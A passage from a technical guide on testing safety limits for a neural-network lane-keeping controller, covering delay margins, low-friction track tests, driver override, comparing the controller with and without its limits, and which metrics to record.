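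To measure how much delay the car can tolerate, the engineer increases the delay in steps, for example 0.05 seconds at a time, until the car leaves its lane. The safety margin is the difference between the delay at that point and the car's normal delay.

The normal delay has to be measured on more than one car, because the time a car takes to reach the commanded lateral acceleration varies even between cars of the same model. *openpilot 0.9.9* therefore included software that estimates this time. comma first ran the software in shadow mode, where it calculated an estimate that was not used for steering.

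Engineers should run low-friction tests on a closed track with plenty of empty space around the lane. On a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.2, stopping a drift of 0.5 m/s takes at least 6.3 cm instead of 4.2 cm. They should test first with a correct grip estimate, then with one that is too high, and repeat both tests while braking. Starting with a small drift and a low speed lets them stop the tests before the car slides badly.

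### Driver override

A driver may need to steer towards the lane edge to avoid an obstacle while the limit is steering the car away from that edge, so every tier of tests should include this conflict. The engineer records how much force the driver needs at the steering wheel and how long the system takes to give way. The *automation safeguards test and rating protocol V1* from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) includes a cooperative steering test.

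Tests in every tier should also cover the driver pressing the brake pedal or the cancel button. During a full correction, the car accelerates inwards at 3 m/s². If the driver cancels then, releasing the steering suddenly could surprise them, while easing it off slowly would delay the return of manual control. These tests should use drivers who don't expect the intervention, on a track or in a simulator, because a test driver who is waiting for it will react faster.

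### Comparing the controller with and without its limits

Simulated runs with and without the limits should use the same network, starting states, wind and sensor noise, so that only the limits differ. The engineer then compares each run without the limits to the matching run with them. Suppose the network leaves the lane in 12 of 1,000 runs without the limits and in 5 with them. The limits might have prevented seven departures and caused none, or prevented ten and caused three. The totals are the same, but in the second case the engineer has three new failures to investigate.

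Running a network without the steering limits it was trained with shows how much it depends on them, but not how well it would drive if it had been trained without them. A fair comparison therefore also needs a network trained without the limits, as in ChassisOptNet's tests.

On public roads, engineers can run the limits in shadow mode while the driver or the existing system stays in control. The log records when the limits would have changed the steering command and by how much, but not what would have happened next, because the car never followed the corrected command.

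### What to record

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention rate | Separate interventions per hour, and the share of commands changed | A weak network or bands that are too narrow |
| Size of correction | Mean and largest difference between the network's output and the applied command | How far the network is from obeying the limits |
| Time outside the band | Total and longest time that the measured wheel angle is outside the band | Slow steering or late tier borders |
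| Smallest margin | Lowest value of h in each run | Near misses |
| Lane departures | Number, greatest distance over the line and duration | Failures of the complete system |
| Band changes | Number per minute | Chattering |
| Lateral acceleration and jerk | Largest values during each intervention | Harsh corrections and possible breaches of regulations |
| Override time | Time from the driver's action until the system gives way | Difficulty taking back control |

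The intervention rate should include both the number of interventions and the number of commands changed. At ten updates a second, ten two-second interventions change 200 commands in total, the same number as one 20-second intervention. The short ones may come from chattering at a border, while the long one suggests a lasting mismatch between the network's commands and the limits.

Time outside the band can add up even when the clamp works every time. If the wheels take 0.49 seconds to come within the new limit after each tier change, 20 changes in an hour total 9.8 seconds.

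Jerk is a poor measure of danger on its own. Criticality Metrics rates its reliability as high but its validity as low for use during driving. A car drifting smoothly over the line has almost no jerk, while a prompt correction that keeps it in its lane may have a lot, so engineers have to read jerk together with the smallest margin.

All of these measures should be broken down by tier, speed and road curvature, because hours of easy driving in the middle of the lane can hide a fault that appears only near the edge.
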